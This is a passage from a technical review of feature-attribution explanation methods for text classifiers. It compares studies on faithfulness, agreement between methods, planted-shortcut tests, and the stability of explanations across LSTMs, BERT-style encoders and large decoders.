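|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Raw area | 37.05 | 31.55 | 37.95 |
| e-SNLI | Divided by F1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| e-SNLI | With floor | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Film reviews | Raw area | 49.05 | 49.04 | 35.87 |
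| Film reviews | Divided by F1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | With floor | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Tweets | Raw area | 37.04 | 35.60 | 36.75 |
| Tweets | Divided by F1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Tweets | With floor | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

With either correction, the CNN keeps a lead only on e-SNLI, and the simpler correction reduces that lead to almost nothing. On tweets, BERT matches the CNN or leads slightly. On film reviews, BERT or the LSTM leads, depending on the correction. Neither correction is as good as normalised AOPC, which would need the trained models and a search over removal orders for each text, but they are enough to show that the CNN's advantage isn't a general finding.

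### Text length and network size

Film reviews have the lowest average in the main table, and Atanasova and colleagues suggest that this is because they are long. That may be right, since LIME, for example, has to fit one coefficient per token and so should need many more altered copies for an 800-token review than for a tweet. But length doesn't predict the order of the three tasks, because tweets are slightly shorter than e-SNLI pairs and still have a lower average. The film-review models also had about 400 times less training data than the e-SNLI models, and the test set had only 199 reviews. Cutting the same reviews to several lengths and repeating the measurements would separate the effect of length from that of the other differences.

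The other suggestion is that explanation methods do worse on large, complex networks such as BERT than on small ones such as the CNN. The study also has no comparison that isolates this cause, because BERT is not only bigger than the CNN but also more accurate and pre-trained differently. If anything, the one change of depth within an architecture suggests the opposite. The LSTM had its highest average, 0.68, on e-SNLI, where it had four layers instead of one, and this was slightly above the CNN's 0.67. But the task changed along with the depth, so the difference can't be attributed to depth alone. Testing the suggestion would require training several sizes of one architecture on the same task to similar accuracy.

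## How far do explanation methods disagree, and does agreement show that they are right?

The 2020 study scored each method's explanations separately. Another approach is to run several methods on the same trained model and text and compare their explanations directly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT sentiment classifier, using a sentence that contains the token "eastwood". Gradient saliency with the L2 norm gives this token the highest score in the sentence, Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle, and LIME and Input×Gradient give it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label can't tell from these scores whether it does.

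### Six methods on one news classifier

Krishna and colleagues measured such differences on an LSTM that sorts news texts from the AG News dataset into four topics with 91 per cent accuracy. They explained its predictions for 7,600 texts with LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and compared every pair of methods on six measures:

| Measure | What it computes |
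|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k words that both methods pick |
| Sign agreement | The same, but a word counts only if its sign also matches |
| Rank agreement | The same, but a word counts only if its position also matches |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but both sign and position have to match |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order |

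The top-k agreement measures used k = 11, a quarter of the average text length. Gradient saliency and Input×Gradient had a feature agreement of 0.61, so they shared about seven of their top 11 words. The gradient methods correlated well with one another. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

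Rank agreement is a strict measure, though. Two methods might produce the same ranking except that one puts an extra word at the top, moving every other word down one place. They would still share ten of their top eleven words, but their rank agreement would be 0 because no word keeps its position. Two random rankings of 44 words would score 1/44 on average, or 0.02. A value just under 0.1 is low but about four times the chance level. It doesn't mean, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, that the methods disagree about 90 per cent of the top words.

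They also ran the methods on tables of data, and concluded that disagreement is worse for text and may grow with the number of features. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which describes loan applicants by twenty features, than on COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven. But even random rankings tend to agree less on top-k measures when there are more features. With k = 5 on COMPAS, two random rankings share 71 per cent of their top features on average, against 25 per cent for the news texts. Rank correlation avoids this problem because it averages 0 for random rankings of any length. On this measure, agreement doesn't look clearly better for COMPAS than for text. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants.

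The pattern of disagreement on the tabular data is what one would expect from the methods' formulas. Gradient saliency agreed strongly with SmoothGrad but disagreed strongly with Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, which agreed strongly with each other. In Han and colleagues' framework, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad both make small random changes to the features, while Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients both scale the whole input. Much of this disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things.

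Sarpong and Commey propose checks to make before calling a disagreement between two methods substantive. The methods should explain the same output at the same level of detail, treat missing words the same way and use the same baseline. Each should also give nearly the same result as it would with much more computation. Krishna and colleagues did something like the last check by adding samples until the scores stopped changing much. But a comparison of gradient saliency with KernelSHAP fails the other checks, since the two methods compute different quantities.

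Few people who use these methods seem to do such checks. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time and Input×Gradient 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, that is, its plausibility. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and 36 per cent had no way of resolving the disagreements.

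### Why studies name different winners

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found that LIME and SHAP agreed more than any other pair of methods, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found the closest agreement among gradient methods. The two studies also differed in model, task and version of SHAP. Krishna and colleagues explained an LSTM that processes news text, while Kamp and colleagues explained a DistilBERT model that compares two sentences.

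Studies also disagree about which methods are most plausible, meaning closest to human rationales. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient methods match human rationales best, while Attanasio and colleagues' results on misogyny detection favoured methods that remove words. Kamp and colleagues found some support for both, and showed that the result depends on k, the number of top-ranked words considered. Removal methods match human rationales better when k is small, and gradient methods need a larger k to do as well.

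The result can also depend on a method's settings, such as how a token's derivatives are combined into one score. Bastings and colleagues report that Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the derivatives, citing Atanasova and colleagues, and that gradients then found a planted word in only 12 to 13 per cent of texts. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, the L2 norm found a single planted word 99 per cent of the time and the mean about 41 per cent. The choice between the two had made hardly any difference to gradient saliency in Atanasova and colleagues' study.

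### LIME's first place, and the metrics behind it

The choice of metric can largely determine which explanation method ranks first. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, SHAP, LRP, Integrated Gradients and attention on five encoders, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, using IMDB reviews and tweets. LIME had the best combined score in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The table gives averages over the five models on IMDB, calculated from the published results.

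| Method | Human agreement | Score change (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrast | Combined, published | Combined, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.007 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.114 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| LRP | 0.30 | 0.679 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.340 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

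*Consistency* works like rationale consistency in the 2020 study, but correlates differences in explanations with differences in attention weights instead of activations. When the explanation is the attention weights, this compares attention with itself, so the score of 0.9999 on every model and dataset follows from the definition and does not show whether attention is a good explanation.

*Score change*, which the paper calls robustness, is the average change in a word's score after a small edit to the text. Dividing every score by ten would make any method look ten times more robust. LRP scores have no fixed limit on this change, but attention weights sum to 1, so in a text of 200 tokens their average change can't exceed 0.01, even if the edit moves all the attention to other words.

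*Contrast* measures how different the explanations are for the positive and negative labels. Attention is bound to score poorly because its weights are the same for both labels.

The remaining measure, human agreement, compares the scores with words that three machine-learning experts marked in 100 texts per dataset. Much of LIME's advantage comes from this measure, without which its lead over SHAP in the combined score shrinks from 0.14 to 0.06. The gap between LIME and SHAP on human agreement is odd, because the two methods are closely related and agreed with each other better than any other pair in Kamp and colleagues' experiment. Different settings may partly explain it.

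The combined score is supposed to be the plain average of the four metrics, with score change subtracted from 1. The published combined scores for Integrated Gradients are well above that average, and the correct ones put it close to attention rather than level with SHAP. LIME ranks first either way, but none of the four metrics tests faithfulness by changing the text and checking the model's output. Mersha and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that LIME's explanations look sensible to people, but little that they are faithful.

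### Single words, pairs of words and phrases

All the methods so far score words one at a time. For a task that compares two sentences, an explanation could instead name a pair of words or a pair of phrases, one from each sentence. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares these three formats on natural language inference (SNLI) and fact-checking (FEVER), using BERT and BART, which combines an encoder with a decoder. Each format was built separately from Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, which gives twelve comparisons across the models and tasks.

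To find phrases, Sun and colleagues built a network in which each word is a point and the score of a word pair is the strength of the link between them. They then used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups, and neighbouring words within a group formed a phrase. Removing a pair of phrases would naturally affect the prediction more than removing a single token, because the pair contains more words. To account for this, they removed the same number of words for every format and counted how often the predicted label changed.

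Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons and word pairs in the other five. Phrases had the best sufficiency in seven, although on FEVER they often failed to beat random phrases. One reason may be that phrases include words that keep the remaining text readable but don't affect the prediction themselves, so including them improves sufficiency but adds little to comprehensiveness.

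Phrases also agreed better with human rationales than single words did, but this was partly due to the format. For BART on FEVER, phrases based on Integrated Gradients scored 70.2 and single words 57.6. Random phrases scored 69.5 and random words 60.9, so the phrases barely beat chance and the single words did worse than chance. The evidence for phrases is stronger on a test of whether explanations pair up the same parts of the two sentences as people do. For BERT on SNLI, attention-based phrase pairs scored 57 on this test and random phrase pairs scored 34.

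The last test, *simulatability*, trains a second model to predict the first model's labels from the input and the explanation together. When symbols in the input marked the important words, phrases helped most in ten of the twelve comparisons according to the paper's tables (nine according to its text). When the important words were instead repeated at the end of the input, phrases helped most in eight. For BERT alone, the count fell from five of six to two of six. The test may also reward explanations that reveal the first model's label, because the words a method marks depend on that label. Sun and colleagues see no such risk, because the explanations contain only words from the input.

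### A test with a known answer

None of these metrics can show which words a model used. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted words that the model would have to use. They inserted invented tokens at random positions in texts from SST-2, IMDB and a dataset of toxic comments, and set the labels according to those tokens instead of the content. They added the altered texts to the original training data, making it 20 per cent larger.

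They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** These tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so the model had to learn the combination.

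The models trained on the mixed data learned the shortcut. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, they were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts gave the label away and the models trained on the mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

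An explanation method passes if it ranks the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked in its top one or top two, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, L2 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
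| Gradient saliency, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

(The figures for Integrated Gradients explain the logit. The unknown-word baseline is for the LSTM and the mask baseline for BERT.)

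The best method for one architecture is among the worst for the other. Gradient saliency with the L2 norm is nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually finds only one of two planted tokens. For the LSTM on toxic comments with the token-in-context shortcut, a user would have to read an average of 26 words down the method's ranking to find both tokens. Input×Gradient does well on the LSTM but finds fewer than half of the planted tokens on BERT.

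Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its layers have residual connections, which carry each token's representation forward unchanged alongside the new computation. That doesn't explain why Input×Gradient fails on BERT. One possible reason is that BERT starts by normalising each token's embedding to a standard size. If Input×Gradient is applied to the embedding just before this step, its scores would be close to zero for every token, because it estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding towards zero and normalisation largely undoes that shrinking. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also shrinks the embedding towards zero, and its results on BERT matched those of Input×Gradient to two decimal places for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

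A method that finds the simplest shortcut can still miss much of a slightly harder one. On IMDB with the LSTM, Input×Gradient found every token in the single-token shortcut but only 35 per cent of the tokens in the context shortcut. LIME has the most even results across the table, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't first test the methods on their own architecture. But it needs enough samples, because in the same IMDB test it found 66 per cent of the tokens with 3,000 altered texts and only 50 per cent with 100.

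These results come from one trained model per combination, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The planted tokens are also unusually easy to find, since each was new to the model and served only to determine the label, whereas a real classifier's evidence is often spread over many ordinary words. Still, the planted-token test gives stronger evidence of faithfulness than a score whose correct value is unknown, and it lets us check whether agreement between methods identifies the ones that work.

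### Is agreement evidence of quality?

Researchers have often treated agreement between explanation methods as a test of faithfulness. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to Jain and Wallace (2019), who argued that attention is not a faithful explanation because it correlates weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Later papers presented higher correlations as a sign that they had made attention more faithful.

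Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, cautiously defend treating agreement as evidence of faithfulness, by analogy with reproducibility in science. They argue that a finding is more likely to be right if researchers reach it by different means, so when one method disagrees with most of the others, the majority is more likely to be faithful. This works only if the methods are really different, they add, since some correlate by design.

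Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as a test of whether explanations are right. The test assumes that there is one ideal ranking and that a method gets worse as its correlation with that ranking falls. But a ranking compresses a complicated model into a list, and several lists can be equally faithful. If two words together signal a contradiction between sentences, there may be no fact about which of them matters more. Methods that rank the two words differently would look unreliable although neither is wrong. In the three-word toy classifier, for example, occlusion and Shapley values rank the words differently and both are correct. Neely and colleagues also measured low agreement on a transformer, and point out that anyone who accepts the test would have to conclude that at most one of their methods comes close to explaining the model.

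The planted-shortcut results give a reason not to trust a majority of methods. On BERT, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline performed identically, and both missed most of the planted tokens. A majority vote among those two and gradient saliency with the L2 norm could well go against the L2 norm, the only one of the three that was right. Agreement between less similar methods is better evidence. LIME and the L2 norm work in different ways, and both found the single planted token in BERT at least 98 per cent of the time, so they must have agreed on nearly every text.

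Disagreement is more informative than agreement when a question has one right answer, such as which token someone planted. Suppose two methods name different top words in a share d of the texts. At least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge d$$

If two explanation methods differ on 40 per cent of texts, at least one of them is wrong on 20 per cent or more of all the texts. Both methods can be wrong even where they agree.

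Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, especially between methods that are meant to compute the same thing. Neely and colleagues found an average Kendall's tau of only 0.28 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, although both approximate Shapley values. With word rankings this different, the two methods can't both be close to the true Shapley values, so a user who sees "SHAP" in a report needs to know which version was used. Kamp, Bakker and Blok later found that the methods that disagree most with the others also tend to be the most biased, which is another reason to examine outliers closely.

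### Raising agreement by changing the model

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, tried to increase agreement between explanation methods, starting with how agreement is measured. In their example, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", one method gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" 1.00. Another gives the first six words scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01 and gives "great" 0.80. Both methods score "great" far above the other words, but Kendall's tau, which compares only rankings, is −0.43 because the six unimportant words are in reverse order. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

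They recommend Pearson's correlation for this reason, and note that it gave higher values than tau throughout their experiments. But it would usually do so anyway. For normally distributed scores,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

so a Pearson correlation of 0.33 corresponds to a tau of 0.21. The averages for DistilBERT were 0.33 and 0.17, so most of the gap is a matter of scale. Pearson's correlation also has the opposite weakness to tau, since one very high score that both methods share can hide disagreement about everything else.

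Their other approach was to change how the model is trained. In both LSTMs and transformers, a word's internal representation may end up describing the sentence more than the word. *Tying* adds a penalty for moving too far from the word's original embedding:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i - e_i\rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, $h_i$ is its final representation, and $T$ is the number of words. A second penalty, *conicity*, discourages the representations from all pointing in the same direction.

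Jukić and colleagues tested both penalties, tying and conicity, on an LSTM and DistilBERT with four datasets, using DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the SHAP versions of each. Tying raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.64 to 0.87 on the LSTM and from 0.33 to 0.55 on DistilBERT. F1 fell by at most 0.03. Conicity improved agreement less consistently, and on DistilBERT it made almost no difference on two of the four datasets. The LSTM averages somewhat overstate agreement between the methods, because DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical explanations for that model before any penalty was applied.

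It isn't clear that faithfulness rose too, because Jukić and colleagues didn't test the faithfulness of the methods they compared. Earlier work had found that these penalties make attention more faithful. They acknowledge that treating agreement as evidence assumes that most of the methods are already close to the truth, which they can't verify. Tying may well help by making words interact less. The model would then be more like a sum of separate word effects, and most methods give the same answer on such a model. That would be a real improvement, but it produces a different model that is easier to explain, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain the original one.

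Jukić and colleagues also found that methods agreed least on the easiest texts. The average correlation between methods was 0.30 on texts that the model classified correctly in all five rounds of training, against 0.44 on texts where it kept changing its answer. They suggest that an easy text contains many words that each support the right label, like "superb" and "brilliant" in the earlier example, so small changes hardly affect the output. Disagreement between methods is therefore not a reliable sign that a prediction is doubtful.

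### Raising agreement by choosing the words differently

Kamp and colleagues changed the number of top words compared, *k*, without changing the model. Their *dynamic k* method keeps a word if its score is above the average for the text and higher than the scores of both its neighbours. This selects separate peaks rather than several adjacent words from one phrase. With DistilBERT on natural language inference, it raised agreement over a fixed *k* of 4 by only 0.02 for Input×Gradient and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. It did not raise agreement for Integrated Gradients over a fixed *k* of 5.

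The follow-up by Kamp and colleagues looked at which words the methods pick. About a tenth of the top four words from Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient were punctuation marks. Where gradient saliency picked the noun in a phrase such as "the ships", Input×Gradient picked the article about half the time. Because the methods often picked different words from the same phrase, Kamp and colleagues counted two methods as agreeing if both picked a word from that phrase.

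Counting phrases instead of words raised average agreement from 0.61 to 0.69. The measure runs from 0.5 to 1 for two methods, so these values correspond to Jaccard similarities of 0.22 and 0.38. But agreement rose by the same 0.08, from 0.58 to 0.66, in the paper's fairer baseline, which shuffles each method's own scores before applying dynamic k. Counting phrases therefore brought the methods no closer together than chance would. Agreement between random selections rose only from 0.54 to 0.57, but those selections were based on four words per text. Dynamic k picks around seven for some methods, and picking more words makes it easier to hit the same phrase.

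Integrated Gradients agreed with every other method slightly less than with a shuffled copy of itself, and Input×Gradient did little better. Kamp and colleagues call the two methods unreliable and speculate that they are among the less faithful ones. They didn't test faithfulness in either of their studies, but the planted-shortcut results for BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, also suggest this. On LSTMs, however, both methods were among the best at finding the planted tokens.

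## Does a model's architecture or size change how reliable its explanations are?

Explanation methods agree with one another much less on a transformer than on an LSTM. Among transformers, explanations appear to be far more stable for large decoders than for small encoders, but the evidence comes mainly from one study, and much of the gap may be due to how that study counted changes.

### An LSTM against a transformer

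Neely and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT on five datasets, with three seeds each, and explained 500 texts per dataset with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Agreement between the methods, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages exclude the pairs Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, because each SHAP method is built on the other method in its pair.

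Two of the datasets contain single texts to classify by sentiment. The others contain pairs of texts. MNLI and SNLI are for natural language inference, and Quora is for identifying duplicate questions. The agreement figures below are calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Input | Accuracy, LSTM | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Agreement, LSTM | Agreement, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
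| IMDB | Single text | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | Single text | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | Pair | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Quora | Pair | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | Pair | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The gap between the two models is widest on sentiment, where their accuracy is almost equal, so a difference in accuracy can't explain it. On SST-2, the tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 on the LSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT. Jukić and colleagues also compared an LSTM with DistilBERT and found a similar pattern.

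This may be because the LSTM classifies sentiment more or less by adding up the effects of individual words, which would make most methods agree. But DistilBERT also differs from the LSTM in depth and pre-training, and the study can't show which of these differences matters.

Numerical error may explain some of the disagreement on DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients both estimate the average gradient along a path, but Grad-SHAP uses randomly drawn points and Integrated Gradients uses regularly spaced ones. With the same baseline and enough points, they should give nearly the same results. The tau between them averaged 0.82 on the LSTM but only 0.48 on DistilBERT, which suggests that on DistilBERT at least one of them was far from the value it would reach with more points. DeepLIFT has a different problem because its basic rule covers units with one input, whereas a transformer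 multiplies attention weights by token representations, both of which depend on the text.

Neither problem is likely to account for the whole gap. If we drop DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP and compare only LIME with the two path methods, the average tau is still 0.39 on the LSTM and 0.16 on DistilBERT.

Methods can also agree on the most important word and still have a tau near zero. In one SST-2 sentence that Neely and colleagues show, nearly every method highlights "technically" on DistilBERT, yet the average tau is 0.01 because the methods order the remaining words differently. Even when agreement is low, some methods may still work well on a transformer. In Bastings and colleagues' planted-word test, gradient saliency with the L2 norm was nearly perfect on BERT and much worse on an LSTM.

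### Text pairs lower agreement only for the LSTM

For the LSTM, average agreement between the five explanation methods falls from 0.66 on single texts to 0.27 on pairs. For DistilBERT, it is 0.10 on single texts and 0.11 on pairs. When attention is included as a sixth method, the LSTM's agreement falls less, from 0.42 to 0.23 by Neely and colleagues' own averages, and DistilBERT's still doesn't fall (about 0.12 and 0.14). The effect of the task therefore depends on the architecture, and testing only LSTMs would have led to the conclusion that methods agree less on pairs.

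However, the LSTM's architecture changes between the two kinds of task. For pairs, it encodes each text separately, then passes on both summaries, their absolute difference and their product. The product makes the effect of a word in one text depend on the other text, and such interactions make explanation methods disagree more. DistilBERT processes a pair as one long text with a separator, so its architecture stays the same. There may also be a floor effect, because agreement of 0.10 leaves little room to fall.

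Another result from the 2021 paper makes the low agreement on DistilBERT harder to explain. Neely and colleagues trained versions of both models that give every token equal attention. This cost DistilBERT one or two percentage points of accuracy on sentiment but 18 on MNLI, so relating particular words to each other seems to matter much more for pairs. If that were the main source of disagreement, the methods should agree better on DistilBERT's sentiment predictions than on its predictions for pairs, and they don't. (The equal-attention models are separate models, so this is only indirect evidence about the ordinary ones.)

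Making the LSTM's attention weights equal lowered its accuracy by less than one point on every dataset. The weights evidently contribute little to its accuracy, so their poor agreement with the attribution methods (0.18) isn't surprising. On DistilBERT, attention's agreement with the attribution methods was 0.17, which was higher than those methods' agreement with one another.

Transformers do well on measures of reliability other than agreement. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, compared an LSTM, a transformer and a QRNN (which combines convolutions with a light form of recurrence), all of which predict words rather than classify texts. The transformer had the most plausible explanations on all but one benchmark, with the LSTM close behind and the QRNN far worse, although the three predicted gender agreement about equally well. When the input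 changed, explanations for the transformer and the LSTM also changed less than those for the QRNN. SmoothGrad was consistently the best method on this test only for the transformer.

### Encoders against decoders

Zhang and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of encoders and decoders. They used occlusion for all six models because a company can use it when it can query a model but can't see inside it. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets, altered each text in 18 ways and checked whether the word with the highest score changed. Across the six models, this gave 64,800 cases. The table shows the percentage in which the top word changed.

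| Model | Type | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 110 million | 41.3 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 47.5 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 125 million | 28.2 | 50.4 | 60.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Decoder | 7 billion | 14.8 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | Decoder | 8 billion | 14.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Decoder | 14 billion | 14.6 | 5.1 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
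| Llama 3.1 | Decoder | 70 billion | 10.2 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 8.3 |

The encoders average 47 per cent and the decoders 12.5 per cent. The gap persists in cases where the predicted label stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues also compared the top five words before and after each change, and the average Jaccard similarity was about 0.61 for the encoders and 0.85 to 0.89 for the decoders. The encoders' instability isn't limited to occlusion, since on a small sample of BERT's SST-2 explanations the top word changed more often with LIME (74 per cent) than with occlusion (59 per cent).

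The results differ greatly by type of change:

| Change to the text | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83.4 | 19.8 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69.2 | 22.1 |
| Typos (swapped or deleted letters) | about 60 | about 15 |
| Synonyms; translation into German and back | 2.7 to 3.0 | 2.1 to 2.2 |

(The paper gives only a relative reduction for typos, 72 to 74 per cent, so the rates in that row are estimates from the overall averages.)

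Some of these changes are fairly large. The study altered 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the letters or words, and at 20 per cent a word like "brilliant" loses about two letters. Deletion can also remove the word the explanation ranked highest, and then the explanation has to change.

Even if every number is right, the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a clean test would need smaller decoders or larger encoders. The models also perform the task differently, since the encoders have an output layer for the labels, while the decoders receive instructions in a prompt and the study reads the label from their next-token probabilities. The Ettin pairs of encoders and decoders, which match in size and training data, would allow a cleaner test if both were fine-tuned in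 the same way.

### Could the decoders' stability be an artefact?

Several results are odd enough to raise doubts about what the study measured. For example, it may have compared positions rather than words, since the flip-rate formula counts a top word as changed even if it has only moved.

This could matter a great deal. Suppose the explanation is perfectly stable and the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of n words. If we delete m words at random, the top word keeps its position only if it survives and comes before every deleted word:

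$$P(\text{same position}) = \frac{1 - m/n}{m + 1}$$

The study deletes 1, 3 or 7 words from a 37-word AG News story. On average, this would change the recorded position 73 per cent of the time even if the explanation stayed the same. The figure is about 44 per cent for a 19-word SST-2 sentence and 96 per cent for a 230-word film review, and the average over the three datasets is about 71 per cent. The encoders' actual rate was 83 per cent, so counting positions could account for most of it.

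The results for synonyms fit a comparison of word positions, because a synonym stays where the old word was. They suggest that Zhang and colleagues didn't simply compare the words themselves, since every replacement of the top word would then have counted as a change. At the stated rates, choosing words at random would replace the top word about 10 per cent of the time, but the reported rates of change are 2 to 3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues may also have matched the words up before comparing them.

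But if the study compared positions, the decoders' top words changed less often than expected. For Llama 70B on AG News, the top word changed in 3.1 per cent of cases, averaged over all six types of change. If top words were spread evenly through the text, deletion alone should have brought that average to about 12 per cent, even if the other five types had never changed anything. The lower figure is possible if top words are usually at the beginning.

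When several words tie for the highest score, the study selects the leftmost, which could make uninformative explanations perfectly stable. Suppose a decoder is so confident that the recorded probability of "positive" is 1 with or without any given word. Every word then scores 0, so the first word is selected both before and after the text changes. Larger models are often more confident, so ties could also make stability appear to improve with size.

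Neither of the study's checks rules this out. Keeping only cases with an unchanged label keeps the most confident predictions. Ties could also raise the top-five similarity, since the rule would pick the first five words both times. For Llama 70B on IMDB, that similarity was 0.906. Two sets of five words that aren't identical have a similarity of at most 4/6, so the sets must have been identical in at least 71 per cent of cases. That is surprisingly high for long reviews, where removing any single word should make very little difference. The paper doesn't report how often ties occurred. Reporting that, or scoring words by the change in the logit instead of the probability, would show whether ties matter.

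RoBERTa's predicted label didn't change in any of its 10,800 cases, even when a fifth of the letters or words were missing, which casts doubt on the encoder results. Few working classifiers are that robust, but an untrained output layer could easily give every text the same label, and its occlusion scores would mean little. The paper doesn't describe any fine-tuning of the encoders or report any model's accuracy on these datasets, so a reader can't check whether this happened. If it did, the study compared working decoders with encoders that hadn't learned the task.

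Back-translation also has a suspiciously small effect. Translating a long review into German and back normally changes some of its words and their positions, yet the top word changed in only about 3 per cent of cases for the encoders, compared with about 60 per cent for typos. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations are stable when the meaning stays the same, but it seems at least as likely that back-translation left most of the texts unchanged or nearly so. Leaving out synonyms and back-translation wouldn't close the gap between encoders and decoders, because nearly all of it comes from the other four types of change.

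The confidence intervals don't help with any of this, and they are too narrow. The interval for BERT on IMDB, 57.4 to 60.7 per cent, is about as wide as it would be for 3,600 independent cases, but these cases are 18 versions of each of 200 reviews, so they aren't independent.

Zhang and colleagues recommend large decoders for uses that face audits, such as finance and recruitment. They report that auditors had objected to an encoder's explanations because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. But they also caution that a stable explanation may not be faithful and can be consistently misleading. Anyone choosing a model based on these results should first check that its explanations don't simply rank the first words of the input highest.

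### Bigger models from the same family

Comparing models within one family holds more of the other factors fixed. The top word changed less often for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama than for the 8-billion version on all three of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, with the average rate falling from 15.0 to 8.3 per cent. For Qwen, doubling the size made almost no difference on SST-2 or IMDB, and most of the improvement came from AG News. If ties are common, though, neither trend is good evidence.

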